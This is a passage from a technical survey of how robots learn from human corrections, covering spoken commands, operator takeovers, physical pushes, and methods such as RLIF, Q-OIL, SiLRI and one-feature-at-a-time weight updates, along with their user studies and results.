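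In a simulated drive past a traffic cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.08 with steering corrections and words together and 0.59 with steering corrections alone. Fifteen non-experts then used a real steering wheel to teach a simulated car. The car learned their task more accurately from steering and words together than from either alone. Participants ranked the combined method highest but did not find it significantly easier to use or more predictable. The words-only version also drew on the steering, because the language model received a description of how each correction had changed the features.

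### Speech as a command

Many other systems treat an utterance as a command, without inferring the reward behind it. They differ mainly in how long the command lasts.

In *No, to the Right* (Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2023), a person controls a robot arm with a joystick, and her spoken corrections change what the joystick does. After "tilt down a little bit", moving the stick tilts the gripper, and she controls by hand how far it tilts. Each correction stays in force until she presses a button to remove it, and the robot learns nothing from it for next time. Twelve people completed significantly more tasks this way than with a joystick that accepted only the initial instruction. Some of them relied on corrections for most of the task, moving the arm along one axis at a time. The system interprets each utterance separately, so it cannot interpret "no, the other way".

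*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses spoken commands as training labels so that their effect lasts longer. One network produces short instructions based on the scene, and a second network carries them out. When a person speaks, her words temporarily replace the first network's instruction. Afterward, the first network learns to produce those words in similar scenes. This applies the imitation of takeovers to language, and it assumes that she gave the right instruction for that moment. On tasks such as packing a bag and cleaning a plate, live corrections raised success at the various stages by 15 to 50 percentage points. After training on the corrections, the robot kept most of this gain without help and began to correct itself, for example by generating an instruction to open the gripper wider before trying a grasp again. The second network does not change, so the robot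 still cannot follow an instruction it lacks the skill for.

*Hi Robot*, by some of the same researchers, uses larger models that can handle remarks such as "that's not trash", which contain neither a direction nor an explicit target. To train it, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) took recorded demonstrations and had a model generate remarks a user might have made just before each step. The demonstrated step serves as the correct response. The robot follows an interjection such as "leave it alone" until the user signals that it can return to its earlier task. It followed instructions far more accurately than a robot that used GPT-4o to choose its commands. A robot without a separate model for interpreting language did not react to live feedback.

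A language model can also determine how long a correction should last. In *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a language model first sorts corrections into those that change the plan, such as "You should open the drawer first", and those that change a single movement, such as "move a little bit to the right". For "a little bit", the robot scales the distance to the size of the object it is handling. After the task, the language model extracts whatever may be useful again, such as a good grasp position or the fact that the user keeps stationery in the white drawer, and the robot looks this up for similar tasks. In the first round, the robot needed less than half as many corrections as a system that treated every correction as a new instruction, and by the third it needed hardly any. Three of the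 researchers gave the corrections, so they knew what kinds of corrections the system could handle.

Two recent projects also store corrections for later use. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) collects them in a "skillbook" with code that worked, and combines related entries into more general skills. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) updates a skill file after each correction. Its user study is designed to test whether advice about placing a cup on a table also helps the robot place a box on a shelf.

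### When the amount matters

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) relies on the person giving the correction to say how large it should be. The person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts it into a direction, a size and a time window. "Slightly" means 30% to 50% of the largest step the controller allows, "more" means 50% to 80%, and "much" means 80% to 100%. The robot adds this movement to its usual actions during that window whenever it repeats the task, but its policy never changes.

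After the researchers moved a real arm's base, its success at picking up and placing familiar objects fell to 10 out of 30 trials in each of two conditions. One corrective sentence for each failing set of trials raised that to 30 out of 30 in both. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. A vision-language model that watched the simulated failures and wrote the same kind of correction fixed none of them in up to ten attempts. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the model could not judge how large the miss was or when it happened. If so, knowing the size of the miss matters a great deal when a robot gets one correction and learns nothing from it, whereas CueLearner could make up for missing sizes with hundreds of labels.

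One weakness of the results is that the researchers wrote all the sentences themselves. Another is that a correction can do harm. When they applied one to every attempt at a simulated microwave task, it fixed 5 of 9 failures but turned 8 of 41 successes into failures.

This kind of sentence also can't fix most failures. Kwon and colleagues examined where two large robot models failed on 90 simulated tasks. In just 22% to 23% of the failing instructions, the robot had chosen the right object and plan but moved too far, too little or too weakly. In the rest, it had misunderstood the instruction, picked the wrong object or abandoned the task partway. Correcting those failures takes a phrase that names a target, such as "the other bowl".

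Even when a phrase names a target, its effect depends on what the robot is already doing. In *RoboThink* (2026), a robot that received the right instruction after starting the wrong task completed the right one in only 7% of attempts. When it retraced its movements before starting again, it succeeded in 91%. The same work shows that a robot can react to a correction without understanding it. One model changed its motion when told about a drift, but moved the same way when told about the opposite drift.

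A spoken correction can also be false. According to *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), earlier systems usually accept what the user says as valid guidance. The paper's system treats a claim about facts or procedures as a hypothesis until the robot's observations confirm or contradict it. A robot could use this method to check a user's claim that a drawer is empty, but not whether the cup should be lower.

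## How good people's corrections are, and what it costs to copy them

Researchers can check whether a correction helped a robot pick up a can, but only the person can say how high her cup should be. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked corrections from eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The participants took over with a 3D mouse whenever they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. They were in control for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 recorded steps.

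To judge each action, Teegavarapu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a reference policy for each task, along with estimates of how valuable each action is. If every step before success reduces the value by 1%, an action that leads to success n steps later is worth 0.99ⁿ. The estimates can therefore be converted into steps, which gives each action a score:

score = steps to the goal after this action / steps to the goal after the best action

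Both numbers are for the case where everything after the action goes as well as possible. An action worth 0.74 leaves 30 steps, and one worth 0.90 leaves 10. If the second is the best action, the first scores 3.

The best possible score is 1. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and takeovers averaged 3.16, so people's takeovers were further from the best behavior than their ordinary demonstrations.

A second measure scores whole takeovers by dividing the reduction in steps still needed by the number of steps the person used. By this measure, 83.0% of takeover segments progressed more slowly than an expert would have, and 30.1% went backward.

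### Often no better than the robot

These results are evidence against the assumption that corrections are optimal demonstrations, but even the weaker assumption that they improve on the robot's behavior often fails. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

The direction reading has the same problem. A single step of the arm is usually too short to overshoot, so if the person's action is worse than the robot's, the change probably points the wrong way. A robot that permanently ruled out weights after every such step would soon rule out the right ones. Coactive learning tolerates bad corrections better, because its guarantee can allow for corrections that help only on average. But the percentages measure how often people did better than the robot, not by how much, so they don't show whether the good corrections outweighed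 the bad ones.

People may have done better than these numbers suggest. The reference policy was trained only on a reward for success, so it may have learned only one way to do a task. If it always grasps an object from the right, it could undervalue a good approach from the left. Teegavarapu and colleagues think such differences explain why the robot's final policy favored different actions than people did, although both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. The controller was also restricted to moving the gripper in three directions and opening or closing it, and could not turn it.

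The score can become very large near the goal. An action that wastes four steps scores 1.1 if the best action leaves 40 steps to the goal, but 3 if the best action leaves two. A small error in the estimated values has the same effect, since two steps correspond to a value of 0.98 and six steps to 0.94. The mean of 3.16 may therefore depend heavily on a few moments just before success. The other measures don't have this weakness, although they rely on the same reference.

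All eight participants were also familiar with controlling robots remotely, which gave them an advantage over most users. The pattern held for every participant and every task. The exact scores deserve little weight, but the study is good evidence that a robot shouldn't assume each moment of a takeover is an improvement.

### What robots learn from poor corrections

Doubts about copying corrections go back at least to *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016). Ten people taught a robot to push one object free of a cluster, both by demonstrating and by labeling the robot's own attempts afterward, as DAgger requires. With 60 trajectories, the policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time and those trained on labels 40%. People who labeled a finished attempt never saw what their suggested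 actions would have done, and their labels could be highly inconsistent. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) tries to compensate by inferring each person's labeling style.

During a takeover, the person sees the effect of each action but has to start from an awkward position. *ROVE* (2026), a project involving XPENG Robotics, studied this on a humanoid robot whose body and dexterous hands copy the operator's movements. After taking over, even skilled operators hesitated, pulled the hand back or needed time to adapt to the robot's posture. When the robot learned from these takeovers with HG-DAgger, which copies everything the operator does, it often learned to hesitate too. It was worse at erasing a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster than a robot trained only on demonstrations.

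The ROVE method scores human takeovers the same way as the robot's own actions. A network estimates how promising each situation is, giving extra weight to the better outcomes in the data. The robot then favors the 30% of all action sequences with the highest estimated advantage. Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task (20 trials per test) and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task (30 trials per test).

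The robot's success also depends on which part of the takeover counts as recovery. ROVE places the penalty for the robot's failure after the operator has finished adapting. When the researchers moved the penalty to the start of the takeover, the operator's hesitation counted as part of the recovery. With nothing else changed, success on the whiteboard task was 50% instead of 65%.

Operators can also keep control for too long. *AutoIntervene* (2026) returns control automatically once the robot is back in a familiar situation. Across seven tasks, this led to a higher average success rate than letting operators decide when to return it, because operators sometimes continued past the recovery and added movements the robot could already do. Takeovers that operators ended themselves still helped more than additional full demonstrations did.

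### Copying where people are consistent

The harm from copying corrections may not be visible at first. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained real robot arms on eight tasks. For about the first ten minutes, HG-DAgger did noticeably better than reinforcement learning. But on one task, hanging a decorative knot on a small hook, its success rate later fell to 40% as more poor takeovers entered the training data. The researchers' method, SiLRI, reached a steady 100% after an hour.

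SiLRI uses the fact that people are more consistent in some situations than in others. They all picked up the knot in much the same way, but their movements varied widely when they tried to get it onto the hook. The robot therefore has to satisfy

distance between the robot's action and the average human action ≤ κ·σ

where σ is the spread of human actions in that situation and κ is a constant. Where people agree, the robot has to stay close to what they do. Where they don't, it has more freedom to follow its own estimate of which action will lead to success.

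Relying less on imitation everywhere would not have worked either. In a final test of 15 trials, two other reinforcement learning methods never hung the knot, while HG-DAgger hung it in 53%.

Zhao and colleagues also compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one at pushing a T-shaped block. The skilled operator averaged 99 steps and the unskilled one 125. After an hour of training, HG-DAgger averaged 63%, but the lower end of its confidence interval could drop to 40%. SiLRI stayed at around 74% and varied less. Each method had only one training run per operator, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the other results.

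### Learning to avoid takeovers

Noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid that situation.

RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) therefore uses the person's decision to take over as its reward signal. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The robot stores the person's actions along with its own, but the method doesn't assume those actions are good. The robot is trained to act so that the person has no reason to step in.

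Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated experts of different skill levels. The table shows results for a two-legged walking robot, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100.

| Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random takeovers at 85% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 |
| About 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 | 70 |
| About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 |

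With enough takeovers, HG-DAgger did almost exactly as well as the expert it copied. RLIF could do far better than a poor expert, but only if the expert stepped in at the right moments. In these simulations, the expert used separate value estimates to decide when to take over, so it could judge the robot's actions well without being able to do the task well.

The theory makes the same distinction. Let a policy's shortfall be the difference between its value and that of the best policy. Then

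shortfall of RLIF ≤ (the smaller of the shortfalls of the expert's skill and judgment) + δε/(1 − γ)

The shortfall of the expert's judgment is the shortfall of the policy the expert judges the robot against. δ is how much worse the robot's action has to be than the expert's before the expert steps in, ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the expert's actions or from the policy used as the standard, and γ is the discount on future reward. The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only the shortfall of the expert's skill, so good judgment can't make up for poor skill in that bound.

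With a real person supervising, an RLIF robot learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It succeeded every time after six rounds, which took 20 minutes. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth 95% of the time.

RLIF needs no signal that the task has succeeded, so it could in principle learn how high to carry the cup. The robot would look for a height where the person stops pushing it, even if that is not quite the height she wants.

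### Treating takeovers as suggestions

Teegavarapu and colleagues used their measurements to develop Q-OIL, an algorithm that makes more use of what the person does during a takeover. The robot gets a reward of 1 for completing the task and a small bonus, usually 0.025, for each step under human control. The bonus encourages it to try actions like the person's. If those actions don't lead to success, the task reward can teach it to do something else.

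A bonus like this can backfire, because the value of an action includes the value of what follows. If a mistake leads to a takeover of 20 steps, the bonuses from those steps could add about 0.45 to the value of the mistake, nearly half the reward for completing the task. The robot might then learn to get into trouble. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two separate estimates:

task value = task reward + γ·(task value of the next situation)

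optimistic value = task reward + bonus + γ·(task value of the next situation)

Both estimate future reward from the task value, which contains no bonuses. A bonus therefore raises only the optimistic value of the takeover action, not the value of the mistake before it. The robot updates its policy to favor actions with a high optimistic value. A small imitation term (weight 0.1) also trains it to copy the person's actions, which helps early in training, when it would otherwise explore at random. As takeovers become rarer, they make up a smaller share of the robot's stored experience, and the bonus has less influence.

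In simulation, the method worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single value estimate, performance fell as the bonus grew.

### Q-OIL against the alternatives

Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, picking up a cube and moving a can, in 48 training runs. Runs lasted 8,000 steps on the first task and 12,000 on the second, and the researchers tested the policies over 100 episodes. Q-OIL had the highest success rate. HG-DAgger made some progress, but Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that it relied too heavily on copying poor takeovers. RLIF did not learn the tasks in the available steps. One possible reason is that people tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, so the last action before a takeover was not necessarily the mistake.

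One person supervised a real robot arm on three tasks: dropping a pen into a bowl, inserting a peg and undoing a shirt button. Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other reinforcement learning methods, and it required almost 30% less human effort. The tests used 20 starting positions for the pen and ten episodes for each of the other tasks.

The most informative comparison is with imitation plus reinforcement learning, because that is Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero. Both methods learned small adjustments to the movements of a pretrained two-armed robot. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 episodes with the bonus and in none without it. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in seven of ten episodes with the bonus and three of ten without it. Training on the backpack task took 17 takeovers with the bonus and 36 without.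 Luck in the test episodes is unlikely to explain the backpack result, but it could explain the coffee bean result, where the difference was only four episodes.

Further simulations varied the quality of the takeovers. When the simulated expert always succeeded, HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest experts, who succeeded in 42% to 58% of attempts, depending on the task. Copying corrections does little harm when the operators are good and the robot is easy to control, which may explain why HG-DAgger did so well in AgiBot's *SOP* and so badly on the humanoid in ROVE.

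Q-OIL, SiLRI and ROVE can all improve on poor corrections because they have a separate signal of success, which the robot with the cup lacks.

### Learning from the behavior that was corrected

A correction gives the robot both a corrected trajectory and an example of what the person did not want. Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons, in *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, tested whether the second is useful. Their robot represents a task as a distribution that describes how much time to spend at each position or cup angle, and plans motions that match it. The distribution is a weighted average of the robot's examples, with negative weights for examples of what not to do. This weighting resembles the preference perceptron, which adds the features of the corrected trajectory and subtracts those of the current one.

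Pang and colleagues first studied how eight people corrected a robot arm that made prearranged errors while inserting a peg, pouring from a cup, and drawing and erasing a square. People typically responded two to four seconds after an error began, so the motion just before a correction was already wrong and could be used as a negative example.

In a second experiment, the robot had to carry a cup upright and clean a whiteboard. It learned either from five demonstrations or from a mixture of demonstrations and corrections that also added up to five. Pang and colleagues compared three ways to use a correction:

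- The robot adds only the corrected trajectory, as a positive example.
- It also adds its motion before the correction, as a negative example.
- It adds both of these and treats the next 1.5 seconds of its original plan as negative too.

Performance was measured over 20 runs after training. With five demonstrations and no corrections, the cup tilted by more than 20 degrees. With one demonstration and four corrections, adding only the corrected trajectories reduced the tilt by more than 30%. Methods that also used negative examples reduced it by nearly 50%, about 20% better than the corrected trajectories alone. On the whiteboard, the third method left about half as much uncleaned area as demonstrations alone, but negative examples gave only a slight advantage over corrected trajectories.

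Wang and Fitzgerald provide related evidence from their 876 corrections. They trained a network to rank the corrected motion above the rest of the robot's original plan, without assuming that either was optimal. These comparisons were particularly effective for inferring the person's goal. Both studies support using a correction as a comparison, although treating the old behavior as a negative example requires the stronger assumption that it was bad, not just worse than the new behavior.

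People sometimes correct a robot's motion when nothing is wrong with it. In the first experiment by Pang and colleagues, people spent about as much time correcting motions with no errors as correcting faulty ones. The researchers had told them what kinds of errors to expect, so they may have made corrections because they were expecting errors. A robot that used those error-free motions as negative examples would learn to avoid correct behavior.

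### How a robot's competence changes corrections

How often people make unnecessary corrections depends on how good they think the robot is. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised 64 attempts by a robot to place a colored shape in the matching hole. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half of the participants and in 75% for the others. Participants believed the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but its motions were fixed in advance.

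People failed to correct 2.8% of the competent robot's failures and 11.3% of the weak robot's. The researchers had expected the opposite, thinking people would trust the competent robot and miss its mistakes. People also made unnecessary corrections to 9.8% of the competent robot's successful attempts, compared with 2.0% of the weak one's. When the robot's motions were direct or made its goal obvious, people stepped in earlier with the competent robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt.

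At these rates, the competent robot would receive about 16 necessary corrections and five unnecessary ones over 64 attempts. The weak robot would receive about 43 necessary corrections and, on average, less than one unnecessary correction. So as a robot improves, a larger share of the corrections it receives may replace behavior that would have succeeded.

The study also supports the assumption that people trade off precision against effort. Corrections that took more force tended to be more precise, but the relationship was weak, so force is not a reliable sign of precision.

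Wang and colleagues advise designers to rely mainly on the corrected motion and to give less weight to what a weak robot did before the correction. This conflicts with the results of Pang and colleagues, whose robot improved more when it also learned from its earlier motion. Wang and colleagues based their advice on observing when people stepped in, and did not train a robot to test it. They also consider an unnecessary correction less harmful than a missed one, since the person still guides the shape to the right hole. That is true if the robot learns only from the corrected motion, but a robot that also uses the replaced motion as a negative example would learn to avoid a motion that would have worked.

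## Which part of a push the person meant

Even a well-aimed push can teach a robot things the person never intended. She touches the arm at one point in its motion, so the robot has to infer what she wants before and after that point. The push may also change something she was happy with. As she lowers the cup, the arm's joints may turn in a way that tilts it, and the robot has to infer whether she wanted the cup lower, tilted or both.

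### Filling in the path around one point

Jain and colleagues' robot assumed that the user wanted to change only the point she had moved. Zhang and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, consider this reasonable for a path with a few widely spaced points. But many planners produce smooth paths with closely spaced points, and moving only one of these makes the arm jerk. The user probably didn't want that, and if she cares about smooth motion, the new path may be little better than the old one.

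Zhang and Dragan instead look for the smallest change that takes the path through the corrected point and leaves both ends where they were. The answer depends on how the designers measure the size of a change. Let d be the list of changes at the points along the path. The squared size of the whole change is

dᵀAd

where A is a matrix that the designers choose. If A is the identity matrix, this is the sum of the squared changes. Moving any other point would add to the sum, so the smallest change moves the corrected point and nothing else.

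A can also have 2s on its diagonal and −1s next to them. The squared size is then the sum of the squared differences between neighboring changes, so a sudden jump counts as a large change. The smallest change now bends the whole path, growing linearly from zero at each end to the full amount at the corrected point.

Suppose the path has five points, all at 0.8 m, and the person lowers the middle one to 0.6 m.

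| New path | Heights (m) | Sum of squared changes | Sum of squared differences between neighboring changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the middle point moves | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| The whole path bends | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The choice also affects how much the robot learns. The robot's features are sums along the path, and total height falls by 0.2 m if one point moves but 0.4 m if the path bends, so with the same step size, the bend changes the weight on height twice as much. Zhang and Dragan saw this effect in their simulations, where the measures that produced wide bends worked best with smaller step sizes. They also tried a bell-shaped bend whose width designers can set.

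In their method, the user places the arm exactly where she wants it at that point. A robot that someone pushes during its motion has only the force to go on. Losey and colleagues convert this force into a bend:

corrected path = current path + μA⁻¹u

Here u is the force at the moment of the push and zero at all other times. The designers have to choose the constant μ (mu), which determines how far a given force moves the path. Bending the path also can't represent every preference. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that preferences about timing would require a different way of inferring the intended path.

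### Wide bends in open and cluttered scenes

To find out which measure works better, Zhang and Dragan simulated scenes with several types of object. Each type had a random weight that made the robot's ideal path approach or avoid objects of that type. They ran 25 scenes for each combination of the number of types and the number of objects per type. The simulated person found the point where the planned path was furthest from the ideal one and moved that point exactly onto the ideal path. The robot then filled in the rest, updated its weights and planned again.

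Wide bends led to lower costs in simple scenes, but narrower changes worked better in cluttered ones, because a bend that takes the arm around one object may bring it closer to another. Suppose a vase stands below the fourth point of the five-point path, and lowering this point by 0.1 m raises the path's closeness to the vase by 0.3. The robot learns nothing about vases if only the middle point moves, but if the path bends, it also raises its weight on closeness to the vase, although the person never touched that part of the path.

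Bending the whole path in straight lines did somewhat better than moving a single point in most of the simulated scenes. The exceptions had both a lot of clutter and many types of object.

Zhang and Dragan then compared these two methods with 26 students, 15 of whom had a technical background. The students taught a seven-joint arm to keep a cup low, over the table and away from a laptop. They saw the ideal motion beforehand and could give up to five corrections with each method. For each correction, a student named a point on the path and moved the weightless arm to a better position. The researchers used two scenes, one meant to favor wide bends and the other to favor local changes.

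The robot's planned paths had significantly lower costs when it bent the whole path (p < 0.0001). The difference was clear in one scene and only marginally significant in the other, so moving a single point didn't do better even in the scene meant to favor it. The students also found that the bent paths better matched what they had in mind. In a survey afterward, they rated the robot that bent the whole path better at understanding the task (p = 0.017) and easier to anticipate (p < 0.0001), and they felt less need to keep correcting it (p = 0.003). They did not find it significantly easier to physically interact with.

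The study also tested where people should correct a path. Some students had to correct the point with the largest error, while others could correct any point. Those who chose freely ended up with lower-cost paths but rated them lower. People may therefore be better at choosing useful places to intervene than they realize.

These results make bending a sensible default for smooth paths in uncluttered rooms. They don't show how wide the bend should be in a new room. The students were also copying a motion the researchers had chosen rather than expressing their own preferences. Zhang and Dragan suggest that a robot could learn the right measure from its user.

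How much of the path a push changes can also depend on how the robot represents the path. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, use a single learning rule that changes nearby points if the robot describes its path as a list of points, but changes the whole path if the robot describes it by features such as height. The rule assumes that people push in proportion to how far the robot's position and speed are from what they want. It tolerated noisy pushes, but when the designers had chosen a seriously unsuitable description of the path, methods without any learning eventually did better.

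Sometimes the person guides the arm through the rest of its motion, so the robot has nothing to fill in but still has to decide what to compare. Wang and Fitzgerald compare the average value of the corrected motion with that of the planned one, but note that an average can hide local differences. They therefore also divide both motions into 30 matching steps and treat the corrected motion as better at every step. This gives the robot more detailed information but requires a stronger assumption. Someone who takes the cup around a laptop may prefer the detour as a whole, even though parts of it are further from the goal than the original path.

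### Choosing the weight that best explains a push

Unintended learning happens when a robot changes a weight because of something the person changed by accident. The all-at-once update is prone to this because it changes the weight of every feature the correction altered. Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan proposed a remedy in "Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time" (2018). According to its abstract, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), real users' corrections are not optimal and do not isolate the fault they are meant to fix.

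The one-at-a-time update assumes that the person wants to change only one weight at any moment. Losey and colleagues derive it by asking what her correction would look like if she were perfectly precise. If she wanted to change the weight θᵢ, she would move the arm onto the path that the robot would have planned with a slightly different θᵢ. The features would then change in the direction

Jᵢ = ∂Φ(ξ_R)/∂θᵢ

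This is the rate at which each feature of the planned path changes as θᵢ changes. Changing θᵢ can change several features, since a robot that plans a lower path may also have to hold the cup differently.

Real people are less precise, so the observed change in features, ΔΦ, won't match any of these directions exactly. The robot assumes that the probability of the change, if the person meant weight i, is proportional to

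exp(|Jᵢ·ΔΦ|)

The absolute value is needed because the person may want to raise or lower the weight. The robot then picks the weight with the largest |Jᵢ·ΔΦ|, the one that best explains the correction.

Calculating Jᵢ during a push is difficult, so Losey and colleagues make a simplifying assumption that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. With this assumption, |Jᵢ·ΔΦ| depends only on the change in feature i, and the best explanation is always the feature that changed the most. The robot updates that feature's weight and leaves the others alone:

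new θᵢ = old θᵢ + η·ΔΦᵢ

The features must be on a common scale, since otherwise a height in centimeters would count for more than the same height in meters. The robot also chooses which weight to change anew at each moment, so a long push can still change several weights one after another.

### When the largest change is the wrong one

Suppose the features are the cup's height and tilt, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the step size is 1. The person lowers the cup by 0.2 and accidentally tilts it by 0.05. The all-at-once update lowers the weight on height by 0.2 and raises the weight on tilt by 0.05, so the robot penalizes tilt slightly less than it should. The one-at-a-time update lowers the weight on height by the same amount and leaves the weight on tilt unchanged.

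Now suppose she pushes on the forearm, and the wrist turns as the arm goes down. The height again falls by 0.2, but the tilt increases by 0.3. The one-at-a-time update picks tilt and raises its weight by 0.3, so the robot wrongly infers that she wanted more tilt and learns nothing about height. With the all-at-once update, the robot would have made the same mistake about tilt, but it would also have learned that she wanted the cup lower.

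The simplification is partly to blame. Imagine that this arm always has to turn its wrist to reach low positions. Raising the weight on height might then change the planned height at a rate of 1 and the tilt at a rate of −0.5, while raising the weight on tilt changes them at rates of −0.5 and 0.5. The full rule gives these scores:

- Height: |1 × (−0.2) + (−0.5) × 0.3| = 0.35
- Tilt: |(−0.5) × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.3| = 0.25

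The full rule correctly picks height, because with this arm even a precise person who wanted a lower path would tilt the cup.

### Tests of the one-at-a-time update

Losey and colleagues first compared the two updates in a simulation where a robot carried coffee across a plane. The simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table and didn't care how close it came to her body. When her corrections were perfect, both updates gave the same result. In another test, her corrections were noisy and tended to pull the cup toward her. Over 100 runs, she corrected the all-at-once robot during 5.24 timesteps on average and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56. The all-at-once robot had learned early that distance from her mattered, so she spent part of her later corrections undoing this.

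The simulation favored the one-at-a-time update, which assumes that people want to change a single weight at a time, because only one weight was wrong. A study with 12 people tested this situation and a harder one. They corrected a seven-joint arm that was carrying a cup too high. In one task, height was the only problem. In the other, the robot also held the cup at the wrong angle. Everyone did both tasks with both updates.

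| What the researchers measured | Only height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between the final weights and the true ones | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Error in the cup's angle on the final learned path | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Error in height on the final learned path | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
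| Force and time spent correcting | No significant difference | No significant difference |

When both features were wrong, the all-at-once robot's weights moved further from the true ones for part of the task, and people had to undo what they had accidentally taught it. The one-at-a-time robot's weights stayed closer to the true ones throughout. Participants rated the one-at-a-time robot better at learning what they meant to change and felt less need to undo their corrections, but they did not feel significantly more successful at teaching it.

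The one-at-a-time update learned the height less well when height was the only problem, which is surprising because this task seems to fit its assumption best. One possible reason is that the robot learned nothing about height from any push that turned the cup more than it lowered it. Because the robot learns only from the largest change in each push, it ignores some accidental changes but also misses some that the person intended.

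The update didn't save people any work in this study, although it had in the simulation. Regret for the robot's motion during the corrections didn't differ overall either. The main benefit was that the robot learned better weights in the harder task, which would matter the next time it carried a cup.

### Whether people really change one thing at a time

The researchers told participants which update the robot was using and how the two updates differed. They didn't tell anyone to correct one feature at a time, but a person who knows that the robot learns only from the largest change has good reason to. Someone who has never heard of features or weights may push differently. The study therefore shows that the update can help informed users, but it doesn't show that people naturally correct one feature at a time.

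Abi Nader and colleagues similarly assume that people usually focus on specific aspects of a robot's behavior when they correct it. They cite the 2018 paper on one-at-a-time learning, but that paper's update also assumes this. The assumption is plausible for speech, since someone who says "slow down near schools" probably has no complaint about the car's lane or route.

A person pushing a robot may care about only one feature but be unable to change it without changing others. In one of Abi Nader and colleagues' simulations, an obstacle stands on an arm's shortest route to its goal. Pushing the arm away from the obstacle often also pushes it away from the goal. How much each distance changes depends on where the objects are, so the larger change may reflect the layout of the table more than what the person wants.

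People may also fix two problems in one movement. If the cup is too high and at the wrong angle, it's natural to lower and straighten it together. A robot that learns about one feature at a time can learn about both only if the feature that changes most switches during the push, or if the person pushes again. Assuming that people correct one feature at a time is most reasonable when there are few features, they can change separately, and the person has time to deal with them in turn. Losey and colleagues used at most three easy-to-understand features, and they acknowledge that real tasks may have many more.

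Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) later found in *StROL* that the one-at-a-time update worked poorly with three or four features. They had 12 people teach a seven-joint arm to carry a cup around a table with a plate and a pitcher. The one-at-a-time robot had significantly higher regret than one using the researchers' own method, and people spent significantly longer correcting it. Some corrected the robot for a long time and it still did the task badly, while others gave up after a few attempts. Mehta and colleagues point out that learning one weight at a time slows learning overall.

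Their method, StROL, can change all the weights but tries to make the update less sensitive to imprecise pushes. Before the robot meets a user, a neural network learns a term to add to the usual update. It trains on simulated people who push with some random error, and its aim is that after as many pushes as possible

‖θ* − new θ‖ < ‖θ* − old θ‖

Each update should therefore bring the robot's weights closer to the person's true weights θ*. Many slightly different pushes can then teach the robot the same thing. The added term is never larger than the original update, so the network can't completely override what the designers built in.

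StROL needs some idea of what people are likely to want. In the user study, its training preferences included those for two of the three tasks. In simulations where it had trained on the wrong preferences, it did no better than the one-at-a-time update. Its advantage over that update may therefore come partly from knowing the likely preferences in advance. The user study also left out the all-at-once update, so it doesn't show which of the two older methods is better with more features.

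### Asking or telling the robot what mattered

If a person says "lower" as she pushes, the robot doesn't have to guess which feature she meant from how much each one changed. To measure how much this helps on its own, Abi Nader and colleagues tested a version of their method in which the words only picked out the relevant features, and the robot learned about those from the push alone. In the simulated drive past a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.30, about half the error with steering alone but about four times that of the full method, in which the words also suggest how much each weight should change.

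In the simulation with the arm and the obstacle, picking out the relevant features only reduced the error from 0.102 with pushes alone to 0.100, while the full method reduced it to 0.044. So even a robot that was always told which feature a push was about could still learn the wrong weight for it. In a pilot study, 12 expert users corrected a real arm by steering it with a 3D mouse while they spoke, and the robot again learned more accurately when it used their words.

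Words can also limit the damage from a mistaken correction. In the driving study, one person said to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering toward it, and the combined method avoided the large error that steering alone would usually have caused. But participants also gave instructions like "move to the right lane" that don't correspond directly to any of the robot's features. The method then relies more on the steering, and much of the original ambiguity returns.

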